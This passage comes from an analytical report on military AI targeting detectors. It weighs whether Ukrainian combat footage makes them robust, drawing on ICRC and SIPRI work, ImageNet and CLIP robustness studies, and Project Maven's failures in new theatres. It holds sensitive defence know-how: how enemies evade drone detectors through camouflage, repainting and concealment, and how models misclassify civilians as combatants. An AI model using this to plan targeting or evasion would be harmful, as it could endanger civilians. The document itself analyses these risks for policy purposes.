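Here w_c is the share of flights that meet condition c, r_c is the chance that such a flight leaves usable footage, and the sum runs over all conditions. Suppose 40% of flights meet heavy jamming, and 20% of these flights leave usable footage, compared with 90% of the others. Jammed flights then supply 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.54), or about 13%, of the collection. If the enemy jams most heavily around its air defences, the collection will also underrepresent air defences. Collecting twice as much footage in the same way would not change the 13% share.

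Labelling errors are harder to notice when a vehicle is well hidden. If neither the crew nor the annotator spots it, the frame is stored as a picture of empty woodland, and training pushes the network to treat the vehicle as background. A test set labelled by the same people would have the same gap, so missing such vehicles would not lower the model's score.

Even a perfect record of one war might be a poor guide to another. Steckler and Winter-Levy, who want the United States to secure access to Ukraine's data, concede that battlefield data lose value as conflicts change character. They also argue that American and Israeli combat data cannot replace Ukraine's, because they come largely from overhead surveillance and operations against weaker opponents. By the same reasoning, Ukrainian data may be of little use in campaigns like those.

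The objection is most serious for systems that classify people. *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a paper by the UNIDIR researchers Yasmin Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément for the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes a vision program that learns to classify people as combatants if they carry weapons. This may work in some regions, but in others civilians carry weapons by custom. Even if the program recognised rifles perfectly, it would wrongly flag 5 of every 100 armed people in a region where 95 are combatants, and 70 of every 100 in a region where only 30 are.

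Afina and Grand-Clément add that a system trained on operations in a place with a different population may wrongly associate certain ethnicities with combatant status. This can happen even if the data has no ethnicity category and every label is correct. If most of the fighters in the footage belong to one group and most of the civilians to another, a network can lower its training error by relying on any visible difference between the groups, such as clothing or skin colour. When the system is later used, it may classify civilians who resemble those fighters as combatants.

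In 2025, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) collected similar cases for *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* from five interviews and a workshop with 15 experts. The cases include men who fire guns at a celebration and worshippers whose gathering makes a building look like a command post. Another case, from the workshop, was a loitering munition (a weapon that circles until it finds a target) that did not attack anyone who raised both arms. Several participants objected that surrender gestures differ between cultures. Surrender is also rare, so datasets contain few examples of it.

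A model can also overlook people. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) warns that software trained on too few images of people in wheelchairs may fail to count them when it estimates how many civilians are near a target. SIPRI notes that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during a conflict. A model built on pre-war data would therefore miss more people as the war went on.

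SIPRI's cases are hypothetical, and its researchers did not test any fielded system. The argument is also much weaker for tanks than for people, because a tank is a military object regardless of local custom. However, Avengers Labs holds labelled images of infantry as well as vehicles.

Supporters reply that even a narrow sample of data from real war is better than a broad sample from other sources. Steckler and Winter-Levy argue that no amount of exercises or simulation can reproduce a live battlefield at this scale, and that synthetic data, though improving rapidly, are not yet a substitute. Even the richest armed forces lack good alternatives. American warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, but the navy captures only a tiny fraction, according to the chief technology officer of its surface forces. Ukraine's collection, by contrast, grows daily, and people with combat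 experience annotate it.

This is a strong reason to start with Ukrainian data but a weaker reason to use nothing else, because new footage from Ukraine keeps the collection current only for Ukraine. An army that expects to fight elsewhere could add local data, and Bruun and Bo agree that more representative data reduce the risk of misidentification. But gathering such data can mean more surveillance of local people, and developers cannot always foresee where a customer will use their product.

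SIPRI also reports the view that smaller datasets specific to one setting make biases easier for users to detect, which conflicts with Kot and colleagues' preference for large datasets. A developer could train a model on the large collection first and then adjust it with a small local one. The benefit would depend on how much local data the adjustment required and whether anyone could collect it before the fighting began.

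### An enemy adapts to the model

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues in its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* that training data can lose their usefulness soon after a war starts. According to the submission, each side keeps trying to act in ways the other does not expect, and this changes the environment for which the other side's developers built their systems.

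Whitty advises American forces to do this deliberately. He says they should record each occasion on which an enemy may have observed their equipment, work out what the enemy's models could have learned from it, and then change the equipment's appearance. A different shade of paint or a slightly altered radio signature might be enough. He also recommends keeping some equipment hidden until battle, and suggests that using a weapon in an unusual way could affect how a model classifies it.

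An enemy can do any of this without stealing a model. Whitty warns that a model can become predictable to anyone who watches it in use. Ukraine has also publicly announced which types of equipment its data collection covers, and Russian crews know how their own vehicles looked when drones attacked.

A detector can lose accuracy even against an enemy who knows nothing about it. Suppose it finds 90% of uncovered vehicles and 30% of those under nets, and the enemy has 50 of each. On the first day it finds 45 uncovered vehicles and 15 netted ones, a recall of 60%. If drones destroy all of these, 5 uncovered and 35 netted vehicles remain. On the second day it would find, on average, 4.5 uncovered vehicles and 10.5 netted ones, a recall of 37.5%. Recall falls because most of the surviving vehicles are harder to detect, even though no crew has changed its behaviour. Real armies replace their losses,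 which would weaken the effect unless the new crews copy the survivors.

The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI describes such systems as particularly vulnerable to failure where opponents may try to deceive or manipulate them. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) adds the risks of hacking and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's. These dangers are smaller in peacetime, and the ICRC concludes that war makes autonomous weapons inherently less reliable. Training on combat data can prepare a model for the deceptions recorded in that data, but the enemy can choose new ones.

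Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives, where targets are not hidden. His estimate is informal and may not refer to the system for which Ukraine's defence ministry reported 70%.

Supporters answer that developers can adapt too. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) Capability* recommends updatable software and machines that soldiers can modify between engagements. Old disguises also stay in the training data, so the enemy has to keep inventing new ones. Hiding also limits the enemy's ability to attack, since a tank kept under a net is out of the fight.

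The outcome then depends largely on speed. If developers need L days to update a model and the enemy makes an important change every T days, the model is out of date for a fraction L/T of the time, provided that L is smaller than T. For Zvook, the acoustic network, collecting recordings of a new drone alone takes about a week. If a new type appeared every ten weeks, the model would lack the latest one for at least a tenth of the time, and if one appeared every two weeks, for at least half. Whitty doubts that armies can easily update models in the compressed time of battle, and thinks a human operator adjusts to something new much more easily than an algorithm does. The delayed release of data makes L even longer for foreign companies on Avengers Labs.

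Another reply compares the detector with a remote pilot. Steckler and Winter-Levy attribute most failed drone missions to the radio link, which self-guiding drones do not need. A detector that the enemy fools half the time could therefore hit more targets than a pilot who has lost the video feed. This is a good argument for using the detector against a tank in an open field, but hitting more targets does not make the detector reliable enough to choose between two vehicles in a village.

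### No collection covers a war

The most general objection, from Holland Michel's 2021 UNIDIR report, is that "there will always be more variability in the real-world data of the battlefield" than in the limited sample developers use to build and check a system (quoted in Popular Science, *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*).

The number of possible situations supports this claim. Suppose a developer sorts frames by 50 types of vehicle, six terrains, five kinds of weather, four kinds of light, three sensors and six forms of concealment. That gives 108,000 combinations, so five million frames spread evenly would provide about 46 for each. Also sorting by ten viewing angles would cut the average to fewer than five. Real footage is also uneven, with thousands of frames of the common combinations and none of many others.

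The unforeseeable failures in Holland Michel's report are especially hard to guard against, as examples in Popular Science show. Soldiers know to watch for an error that testing has revealed, such as a camera mistaking trees for civilians. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for people, and this never happened in testing, they have no reason to doubt the sensor until the shooting is over. One error can also lead to others, as when a reconnaissance drone wrongly reports that an area has few civilians and the soldiers who act on the report have no time to check it.

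More testing reduces this danger slowly. If a detector makes no mistake of a certain kind in n independent trials, the rate of that mistake could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. A thousand trials without such a mistake are therefore consistent with up to about 30 mistakes in 10,000 uses. This limit holds only if the trials resemble the conditions of use.

Critics therefore don't want reliability to depend on training data alone. The ICRC recommends that developers of decision-support software test it in settings that imitate enemy deception and realistic civilian behaviour. They should test it again whenever its purpose changes or a modification alters its function or effects, and tell users if it has been tested only in simulation. Armed forces should use it only for tasks and settings in which it has passed rigorous tests. This advice is hard to combine with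 frequent retraining, because each round can change how a model behaves, so an army that retrains its model every week would also need to test it every week.

The ICRC also proposes strict limits on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Whoever activates such a weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The ICRC argues that this person must judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and period of operation, and can do so only if the possibilities are few. It would ban weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would also ban those that target people, because people's movements and behaviour vary too much for a general target profile. The remaining weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as radars and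 warships, in places without civilians. The ICRC would also limit their area, duration and number of strikes, and require human supervision.

Supporters of combat data try to make the data broad enough to resemble the war. The ICRC would instead limit the weapon's task until its user can foresee the results. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons in service already work under such limits. Many are defensive systems that stay in one place and attack incoming missiles. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted also opposed using AI-enabled autonomous weapons in populated areas, where they thought representative data would be hardest to obtain.

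The ICRC's proposal would not affect some Ukrainian practices. Its definition of an autonomous weapon covers a drone that searches an area and attacks what it finds, but not one that guides itself to a target chosen by its operator. Operators at the Ukrainian companies that Military Times interviewed still make the final decision to strike, which Matviyuk said is meant to protect civilians. He also said his company supports using people "less and less" in the drone operator's job, so he may see the human decision as temporary.

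An operator helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes as the model. Suppose a detector raises 100 alarms, of which 70 are real. An attentive operator with a clear picture might reject 24 of the 30 false alarms and 4 of the real ones, which raises precision from 70% to 92%. A tired operator looking at the same blurred image as the model might reject 4 real alarms but only 6 false ones, and precision would then be only 73%. SIPRI warns that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output, especially when it arrives quickly and in large amounts, and recommends checking it against other sources. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) likewise links undetected failures in real use to gaps in validation and too much trust in the output.

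Kot and colleagues could accept much of this, since they also want testing and do not claim that combat data are sufficient. The ICRC includes historical combat data among the sources developers may need. The two sides differ more over what to prioritize next. In *War Machine Learning*, a Finnish doctoral dissertation, Vasankari (2026) calls the data ecosystem both the main constraint on military AI and the greatest opportunity for advancing it, which suggests investing in data first.

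Supporters have two further replies. First, a network does not need an example of every combination, because one that has learned to recognise tanks in snow and tanks at dusk may also recognise a tank in snow at dusk. Second, self-guiding drones are most useful where jamming cuts off the pilot, and there it cuts off the human supervisor too. An army that insisted on a human decision at the moment of impact would lose part of the advantage it bought the software for. The ICRC would accept that loss, but an army short of soldiers may not.

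### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about how much risk to civilians is acceptable, which data cannot settle. Much of the rest depends on factual questions:

- How much of a model's robustness comes from combat footage, and how much from the network, the training method or other kinds of data? If a model trained on staged and synthetic images did almost as well, the case for collecting combat footage on a large scale would be much weaker.
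- How much accuracy does a model lose in a new region, season or phase of a war, and how much local data does it take to recover? A small loss that developers can repair cheaply would answer most of the narrow-sample objection for vehicles, though perhaps not for people.
- How common are wrong labels and outdated records, and do their effects shrink as a collection grows? Random mistakes may largely cancel out, but a mistake that every annotator makes will not.
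- Can an enemy deceive a model or corrupt its data faster and more cheaply than developers can respond?
- Do tests predict how a model will fail in combat, and do operators notice the failures that the tests missed? If they usually do, an army can safely use a less robust model. If they seldom do, the ICRC's limits on where and against what a weapon may be used become much more important.

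## How much of a model's robustness comes from its training data

Whether combat footage makes a model robust depends partly on how much training data of any kind can improve robustness. Developers seeking a more robust detector can also choose a different network, change the training method or build a larger model. Researchers have spent years separating these effects, mostly with ordinary photographs, and their results suggest that data matter more than most of the alternatives. Varied data that include the conditions of use help much more than additional data of the same kind.

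### Separating robustness from accuracy

Much of this research uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled web photographs in 1,000 classes. For years researchers compared their models on one fixed set of ImageNet test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set as much like the original as they could. They took photographs from the same website and about the same period, and hired online workers to check them under the original instructions. Models still lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new set, and the best one fell from 83% to 72%.

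Chance could not explain the drop, because with 10,000 new images the margin of error was only about one point. Gradual tuning to the old test images was also an unlikely cause, because the newest models should then have lost the most, but the more accurate models lost slightly less. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest images from their pool, the models almost regained their old scores. A small difference in how people picked the images was therefore enough to cause the drop. A team building a test set of military vehicles makes the same kind of choice when it decides which blurred frames to discard.

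Across all the models, the old and new scores lay close to a straight line:

expected new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

A line like this makes it possible to separate robustness from general accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define effective robustness as a model's accuracy on shifted images minus the accuracy that its standard test score would lead one to expect:

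ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is the score on the standard images, acc₂ is the score on the shifted images, and β is the line fitted to ordinary models. Suppose model A scores 75% on the standard images and 66% on the shifted ones. The line predicts 1.11 × 75 − 20.2 = 63% on the shifted images, so A's effective robustness is about +3 points. Model B scores 82% and 70%. The line predicts 71%, so B's effective robustness is about −1 point.

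A soldier should still prefer B, which is right more often on both tests. Effective robustness indicates whether A's training protects it against the shift or A is just a good model in general. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted images when a developer applies a particular technique to a model. A technique can improve one and harm the other, as when training on deliberately deceptive images raised effective robustness on video frames but lowered accuracy on them.

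If a company adds combat footage to its training data and its detector improves by ten points in snow, the footage may have made the detector more robust to snow, or it may have improved it in all conditions. Both improvements are useful, but only the first would support the argument that combat data have special value.

### What more data did for 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some conditions were natural shifts, meaning unaltered photographs or video frames from another source. Others were synthetic, such as added noise, blur or simulated fog.

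Better network designs scored higher on the shifted images, but only by about as much as their scores on the standard test predicted. Under natural shifts, most of the 86 models built specifically to be robust also did no better than their standard test scores predicted. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts.

Even this gain was small on the rebuilt ImageNet test. One model trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points. In the best case, extra data narrowed the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. The gain was also unreliable. Of two models trained on the same Google collection of 300 million images, one had an effective robustness of +1.1 points and the other −0.2. The models differed in network and training method, so the data alone did not determine their robustness.

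To test whether the amount of data mattered by itself, Taori and colleagues trained models on random portions of ImageNet, from one half down to one thirty-second. Models trained on less data were less accurate, but their effective robustness on the rebuilt test did not change, because their results still fell on the same line when accuracy on the rebuilt test was plotted against accuracy on the original.

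More of the same data can still be worth collecting. On the line Recht and colleagues fitted, a model that improves from 70% to 80% on the old test gains about 11 points on the new one. But when conditions change, it will still lose about as much accuracy as any other equally accurate model. If this carries over to drone video, another million frames from the same sector of the front would make a detector more accurate but leave it almost as sensitive to a change of sector.

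Taori and colleagues note that this experiment covered only collections smaller than ImageNet, and that the amount of training data might start to matter once a model classifies nearly all the original images correctly.

### Why CLIP was more robust

Earlier gains from data had been small, but OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, gave more encouraging results. CLIP was trained to match 400 million web images with their accompanying text. It can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a truck", without further training on labelled examples. Ordinary ImageNet models lost about 12 points on the rebuilt test, while CLIP models lost about 6. CLIP's advantage was much larger on drawings and on objects in unusual positions.

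CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so its success did not show which difference was responsible. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible explanations: the number of images, their variety, the use of text in training, the use of text when classifying, and the mathematical objective minimised in training.

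To isolate the role of text, the researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They then trained one network on these images with the text, as CLIP was trained, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The two were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than CLIP.

Fang and colleagues next removed most of the text but kept a varied set of images. They trained a network to learn visual features from 15 million Flickr photographs without the captions, then gave it labels for about 11% of the photographs, found by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under the shifts, against 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. Both were more robust than ImageNet models of similar accuracy. Changing the phrases used for classification or the training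 objective also made little difference, so they concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause of the robustness.

The conclusion is well supported for the models they trained. But those models were right less than 40% of the time on the standard test, and a much more accurate model might behave differently. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

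The Flickr experiment may be the most useful part for armies, because Ukraine has labelled only a tiny fraction of its combat video. A network trained first on unlabelled video and then on a much smaller labelled set might benefit from the variety of the whole archive. But Flickr photographs are far more varied than drone video, so the benefit could be smaller.

### Had CLIP already seen the test?

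CLIP's training images came from all over the web, so they could easily have included pictures like those in the tests. A model trained on thousands of sketches is not adapting to a new kind of image when it recognises another sketch.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, first confirmed that CLIP is more accurate on test images that resemble its training data. It correctly classified about 35% of test sketches with no close counterpart in the training data, and up to 69% of those with near-duplicates. They then removed every training image that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet photograph did, about 8 million of 201 million images, and retrained CLIP from scratch.

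CLIP's accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8% after retraining. A model trained on ImageNet with the same score on the standard test would be expected to reach only about 14% on sketches, so the retrained CLIP still had an effective robustness of roughly 31 points. Near-copies of the test images explained little of CLIP's advantage.

But removing the closest matches left many other drawings in the training set. A sketch of a dog might be gone while sketches of cats and horses remained. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled thousands of images by hand as photographs, renditions (drawings and other artistic depictions), or something in between. They trained a classifier on these labels and used it to sort the whole collection. They found that at least 11 million renditions remained after the earlier removal.

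They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that were almost all photographs, and compared it with models trained on the same number of images in other mixtures:

| Training images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random selection from the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
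| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. The proportional loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so adding more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions.

Replacing 13 million photographs lowered accuracy on photographs by 0.7 points and raised it on renditions by 23 points. Given those changes, the mixed model is more accurate overall if renditions make up more than about 3% of the images in use. Replacing another 3 million photographs raised accuracy on renditions by only 1.3 more points.

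This indirectly supports the case for combat data. Thermal video of a tank under a net may differ from a daylight photograph of a tank at least as much as a drawing does. If so, no quantity of ordinary photographs would fully replace such video. The result also suggests that an army might not need much combat data, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in the 2024 study that models which had seen more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

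### More footage from one source, or more sources?

If variety matters more than quantity, it seems a developer should combine as many sources as possible. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Quality Not Quantity* with CLIP models trained on six web collections, including photographs from Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia and the stock-photo company Shutterstock.

No collection was best for every shift. Shutterstock's images gave the best results on sketches, while Reddit's gave the most robustness to objects in unusual positions and settings. Wikipedia's images, though carefully curated, did not always beat lightly filtered collections.

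Nguyen and colleagues then trained a model on 7.5 million images from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION, a large general web collection, hoping it would combine the strengths of both. Its effective robustness was between that of a model trained on 15 million Flickr images and that of one trained on 15 million LAION images. The same was true when they used all 30 million images.

Suppose footage from country A gives a detector 6 points of effective robustness in snow and none in desert, while footage from country B does the reverse. An equal mixture might give 3 points in each. An army that knows it will fight in snow should train mainly on A's footage. The mixture is better only for an army that doesn't know where it will fight and wants to avoid the worst result.

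Nguyen and colleagues found that averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on a different dataset, predicted how robust a single model trained on the combined data would be. Two allies could therefore estimate the benefit of pooling their footage before moving any of it. They would first have to check that the method works for detectors, because Nguyen and colleagues tested it only on models that assign one class to each image.

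Results from simulated driving are more encouraging for mixed training data. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained models to steer a car from camera images, then changed the surroundings, season, weather, time of day and type of traffic, one or more at a time. Training on several environments instead of one raised the success rate in unfamiliar urban conditions from 60.6% to 70.1%, with a small loss in the original conditions.

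The two findings are compatible. Nguyen and colleagues compared each mixture with the best single source for a particular shift and corrected for general accuracy. Mallak and Maalouf reported success rates without that correction and started from a model trained in only one environment. Adding a second source is likely to help a model if its first source suits the task poorly, but may weaken the model if the first source already suits the task well.

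Leaving out training data can also work. In the 2023 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues selected the 100 million images that most resembled six standard test sets, and CLIP performed about as well after training on these as on a collection twice the size. But they knew what the tests looked like when they chose the images. A developer who similarly picks footage to resemble last winter's fighting doesn't know what conditions the model will face next winter.

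### What large pretrained models change

Developers now usually start with an image model that has already learned general visual features from a huge collection of images, then adapt it to their task with a smaller set of labelled examples. If the original model already handles fog, blur and odd angles, training it on combat footage will improve its robustness less.

Older robustness tests cannot show how well these models handle new conditions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that the standard test of damaged images uses blur, noise, weather effects and compression faults, all of which occur in web collections. They therefore designed six distortions that rarely appear online. One rebuilds a picture from tiny unrelated pictures, and another covers the picture with stray image patches.

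They tested 58 models and 19 people. Most models did much worse than on the older test, and the differences between them were far larger. But the best models matched or beat the best people, so some large models can recognise familiar objects in images damaged in ways they have almost certainly never seen. The task was to choose one of 16 broad categories, such as "dog" or "car and truck", which is easier than telling two types of armoured vehicle apart.

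Detectors also benefit from pretraining. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a detector built on a pretrained network of 7 billion parameters. Its developers left that network unchanged and trained only a detection component of 100 million parameters. The detector's average precision was about 66 out of 100 on a standard set of everyday photographs, and about the same on a set that shows the same classes of object under six kinds of shift.

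Larger models are not always more robust, though. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measured how much small changes to an image altered the features a model extracts from it. It found that larger versions of CLIP were generally less stable than smaller ones. Network design had a more consistent effect than size. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate each patch to the others, were generally more stable than ResNets, an older design that passes small filters over the image. Whether CLIP or DINOv2, a model pretrained on images without text, was more stable depended on the type of change.

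*Robust Onion* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about detectors that search for objects by verbal description. How well they withstood visual distortion depended mainly on the backbone, the part of the network that turns pixels into features. The rest of the design and the choice of pretraining mattered less, and changing the wording of the description had very little effect. In pixelated images, one detector could still find three or four objects, but when there were many it drew a single large box around all of them. A drone using such a detector might count a distant column of vehicles as one target.

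These two papers seem to contradict Fang and colleagues, who found that data mattered far more than anything else they tested. Much of the conflict probably comes from the choice of test images. The 2026 papers used damaged copies of existing images, while Fang and colleagues used new images from other sources. Taori and colleagues had already found that robustness to one is only weakly related to robustness to the other. Across their models, the correlation between effective robustness to artificial damage and effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test was only 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match. A better backbone may therefore be the right remedy when a video link is noisy, while more varied data may be the right one when the landscape is unfamiliar.

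Mallak and Maalouf compared several of these factors in one set of driving tests. Their simulator builds realistic scenes from recordings of real drives. All the models in the table learned from 14 recordings of the same conditions, a rural road on a dry summer day. The success rates are averages over tests that changed those conditions.

| Driving model | Mean success in changed conditions | Time per decision |
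|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (the family to which ResNets belong) | 40.4% | about 7 ms |
| Vision transformer | 57.2% | about 17 ms |
| Vision transformer with DINO features | 84.0% | about 40 ms |
| Vision transformer with CLIP features | 86.4% | about 67 ms |
| Vision transformer with BLIP-2 features | 88.5% | about 2,355 ms |

Changing the network added about 17 points, and pretrained features added another 27 to 31. Increasing the number of recordings from 5 to 14 added only about 5 points to the plain vision transformer, raising it from 52.4% to 57.2%. The paper's abstract gives a gain of 11.8 points for the same increase, which is still less than either of the other gains.

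Much of the improvement came from data that nobody had gathered for driving, because DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2 learned their features from enormous image collections. The result therefore does not show that model design matters more than data. The figures are also plain success rates, so part of each gain may reflect better driving in all conditions. Effective robustness would have subtracted that part.

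The last column shows why an army cannot simply put the largest model on every drone. At 30 metres a second, a drone would fly about 70 metres in the time the slowest of these models takes to make one decision. The cheap chips on an expendable drone would probably take even longer. Large pretrained models are easier to use on a server that analyses video from many drones.

### Synthetic images and other substitutes

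A country without combat footage can alter the images it has or generate new ones by simulation. A simulation program can place a tank under a net in every kind of weather, and it records the tank's exact position, so nobody has to draw a box around the tank by hand.

Taori and colleagues found that models trained on artificially blurred or brightened images gained no substantial effective robustness to photographs from a new source. Some artificial changes did help with particular shifts. Combining two methods for altering training images gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on artistic renditions, although the best model trained on extra real data reached 29.1. Training on simulated fog may help a network cope with simulated fog, but real fog also changes the light, how drivers behave and how high drones fly.

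These experiments altered existing photographs, and a full simulation of a vehicle and its surroundings could do better or worse. Mallak and Maalouf's driving study does not show which, because they tested their models only in the simulator. In military research, Vasankari reports that systems that learn by trial and error are hard to transfer from simulation to real use because realistic simulators and operational data are in short supply. Designers need measurements from the real environment to make a simulator realistic, so synthetic data may reduce the demand for combat data without ending it.

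In Vasankari's work, a model that searched sonar images failed because the sensor data were poor. Neither a pretrained network nor a larger archive can restore detail that the sensor never captured, so in such cases money may be better spent on the sensor.

In the experiment with photographs and renditions, photographs alone were a poor substitute for renditions, but they greatly reduced the number of renditions that a model needed. A similar trial could compare synthetic images, real images and a mixture of both to see whether the same pattern holds. If it does, a developer with a good simulator would need some combat footage, but much less than one who started from nothing.

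None of the experiments with photographs or simulated driving included combat footage, and most tested models that only had to name the main object in a picture, so they cannot show how much combat data would improve a military detector. They do suggest that combat footage helps most where it shows things that are rare elsewhere, such as improvised armour seen through a thermal camera. It probably helps less with blur, compression faults and ordinary bad weather, which web images already contain. Another thousand clips of the same road should help least.

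To measure how much combat data a pretrained detector still needs, a developer could adapt copies of it using 0, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 combat frames, drawn from as many different encounters as possible, and test each version on the same later footage. If recall stopped improving after 10,000 frames, an ally could get most of the benefit from a small, well-chosen sample. If recall were still rising steeply at 100,000, the size of Ukraine's collection would be an advantage that other countries could not easily reproduce.

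## Whether models keep working in a new theatre, season or phase of a war

The experiments with photographs suggest that a detector trained in one place will lose accuracy in another. The fullest public record of this in military use probably comes from Project Maven, the US programme to recognise objects in drone and satellite imagery, because the Pentagon has tried Maven's models in Somalia, Afghanistan, the Philippines and Ukraine. Much of the detail comes from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), the programme's budget is secret and reporters have long been unable to learn about the programme through freedom-of-information requests. The public accuracy figures are therefore available only without the test images used to measure them.

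Detectors are only one part of the programme. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the software, built by Palantir, that puts the detectors' findings on a map alongside other intelligence. The US command for the Middle East was feeding it 179 data sources in 2024. The software can still be useful if a detector fails in a new country, and the accuracy figures below apply only to the detectors.

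### From Somalia to the Philippines

The Pentagon launched Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Much of the early training footage came from the Middle East, where American drones were already flying, as Manson explained in The Wire China's *Katrina Manson on How AI is Changing the Nature of War* (2026). The team also had access to several years of older video, but it was stored in cupboards and did not work with current systems, so the team had to arrange a new supply of footage.

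Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who ran Project Maven, pushed the armed forces to use barely tested models in live wars. He believed that models would improve only through use, according to *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's book. The team began in Somalia in 2017, partly because a failure there would upset fewer people, Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*.

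The first models failed. They examined each frame of video separately, so the marker on an object flickered whenever the model missed the object in a frame. They also marked far too much, and labelled clouds as flying school buses. The operators found this distracting and disconnected the software. Someone who knew the work of drone analysts then joined the operators, persuaded them to try again and helped them adjust the display. They had to decide, for example, whether to mark a person with an outline or with a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder.

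During a live raid, a model detected a person hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen, and some sceptics changed their minds. Kraus reports that more than half of the models' detections were still wrong. Precision below 50% can be tolerable when a person checks every alarm and missing one fighter could lead to deaths.

In Afghanistan the next year, the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings, but it improved. The Economist's review of Manson's book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. This is a single case, and people are more likely to retell a success than a miss.

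The review also gives the best-known figures on transfer, in which models fell from a 70% success rate in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that the objects in the Philippines were different too, and put the accuracy there at "30 percent ... or lower".

The training data may explain only part of the 40-point fall, because people under trees may be harder to find for any model, including one trained in the Philippines. Separating the two causes would require the score of a model trained on the same amount of Philippine footage, which nobody has published. If such a model scored 45% there, 25 of the 40 points would reflect harder images and 15 the use of a model trained elsewhere. If it scored 70%, all 40 points would reflect the use of a model trained elsewhere, and local footage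 could in principle recover them.

The Afghan figure probably also overstates the models' performance, because the team had spent months finding and correcting mistakes in desert conditions. Nobody had yet done this work in the Philippines. An army at the start of a new war would likewise be using models that developers had not yet tuned for the conditions there.

### Snow and wrecked tanks in Ukraine

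When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American forces in Europe set up a cell to find targets and share them with the Ukrainians. Maven's models could not recognise objects in snow and struggled with tanks. They also could not pick out tanks whose turrets had been blown off, so they were no help in judging whether a strike had worked or needed repeating. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%, according to Manson's interview with The Wire China.

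According to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the Americans responded by gathering more satellite images, including pictures of the long Russian columns heading for Kyiv, and asking companies such as Microsoft and Amazon to retrain their models overnight. The models' scores began to rise again, though Manson gives no final figure. By May, Kraus reports, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was regularly passing on "points of interest", a term chosen to avoid the word "targets". With Maven's help, it sent 70 some days and 267 on the busiest.

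These counts show that soldiers found the system useful within about three months, but they don't measure its accuracy. They also suggest that armies can fix this kind of failure if they can collect local images. The United States had satellites and the help of large technology companies, and it was not itself under attack. Manson points out that an army's need for models that suit the terrain and the enemy's weapons is greatest in the opening days of a war.

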